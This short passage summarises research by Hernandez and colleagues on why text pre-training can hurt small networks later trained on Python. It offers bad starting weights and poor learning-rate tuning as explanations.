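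Hernandez and colleagues compare pre-training in these cases to a particularly bad set of starting weights. A small network may adapt so closely to text that it cannot fully readjust to Python, even with 10 or 100 times the Python normally needed to train a network of its size. This problem is not visible when data is scarce, because the pre-trained network is then compared with one that has hardly learned anything.

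Poor tuning could also be responsible. The researchers used settings designed for training on text from scratch, and they tried only a few other learning rates, all for larger networks with little data.
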